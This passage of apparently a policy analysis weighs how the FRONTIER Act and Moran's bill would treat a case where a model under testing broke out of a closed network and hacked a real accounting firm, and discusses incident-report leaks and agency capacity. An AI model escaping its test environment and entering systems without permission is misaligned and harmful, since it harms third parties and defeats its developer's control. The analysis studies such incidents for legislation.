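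Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer could argue that it never lost control, because its engineers could have shut the model down at any moment. An official could answer that a model reading a stranger's files has escaped the limits its developer set. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk uses the phrase "evading control", so a lawyer might argue that "loss of control" must mean something else, perhaps something more lasting. The official's reading seems more natural, but the bill would be better if it defined "loss of control".

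Moran's bill lists unauthorized access to systems, which describes the model's attack on a real firm. The bill excludes behavior that comes solely from an evaluation designed to produce it, if the model isn't in production and the behavior doesn't indicate what the model would do there. The model wasn't in production, but the developer designed the test to produce hacking inside a closed network. To use the exclusion, the developer would have to explain why breaking out and attacking a real firm doesn't indicate how the model would behave after release. The bill would apply only if Commerce had first designated the model and its developer as covered.

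Suppose the model had instead broken into the accounting firm because an engineer typed the wrong address into the test instructions. The developer would have a much stronger argument that it kept control of the model, and the break-in would no longer count as uninstructed under the federal practices. The effect on the accounting firm would be the same. A list of reportable incidents that included entering another organization's system without its permission would cover both cases.

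### Leaks, workload and weak agencies

A collection of incident reports would be valuable to criminals and foreign governments because it would describe which safeguards failed and how. The FRONTIER Act limits access to staff who need the information, but it also lets state attorneys general opt in to receive the reports, which could put copies in dozens of offices. Moran's bill requires the Secretary to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of each report, within 48 hours if serious harm is imminent or ongoing. Every extra recipient makes a leak more likely and gives companies another reason not to report. Reports could leave out technical details that would help someone repeat the attack, and officials could inspect those details at the company.

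The workload objection is stronger for some designs than for others. A small team could handle a few hundred short reports a year, but independent investigations need engineers who understand frontier models, and companies pay those engineers very well.

The Commerce Department's AI safety center, the federal agency best placed to help, has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It has also stopped publishing its research. It could receive a notice that an agent had escaped and have nobody free to call the company.

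The FRONTIER Act would replace the states' reporting rules with its own, so companies wouldn't have to report the same breach to several offices. But the office that would receive the reports doesn't exist yet, and the fees in the bill's registration section would cover only the cost of registering developers.
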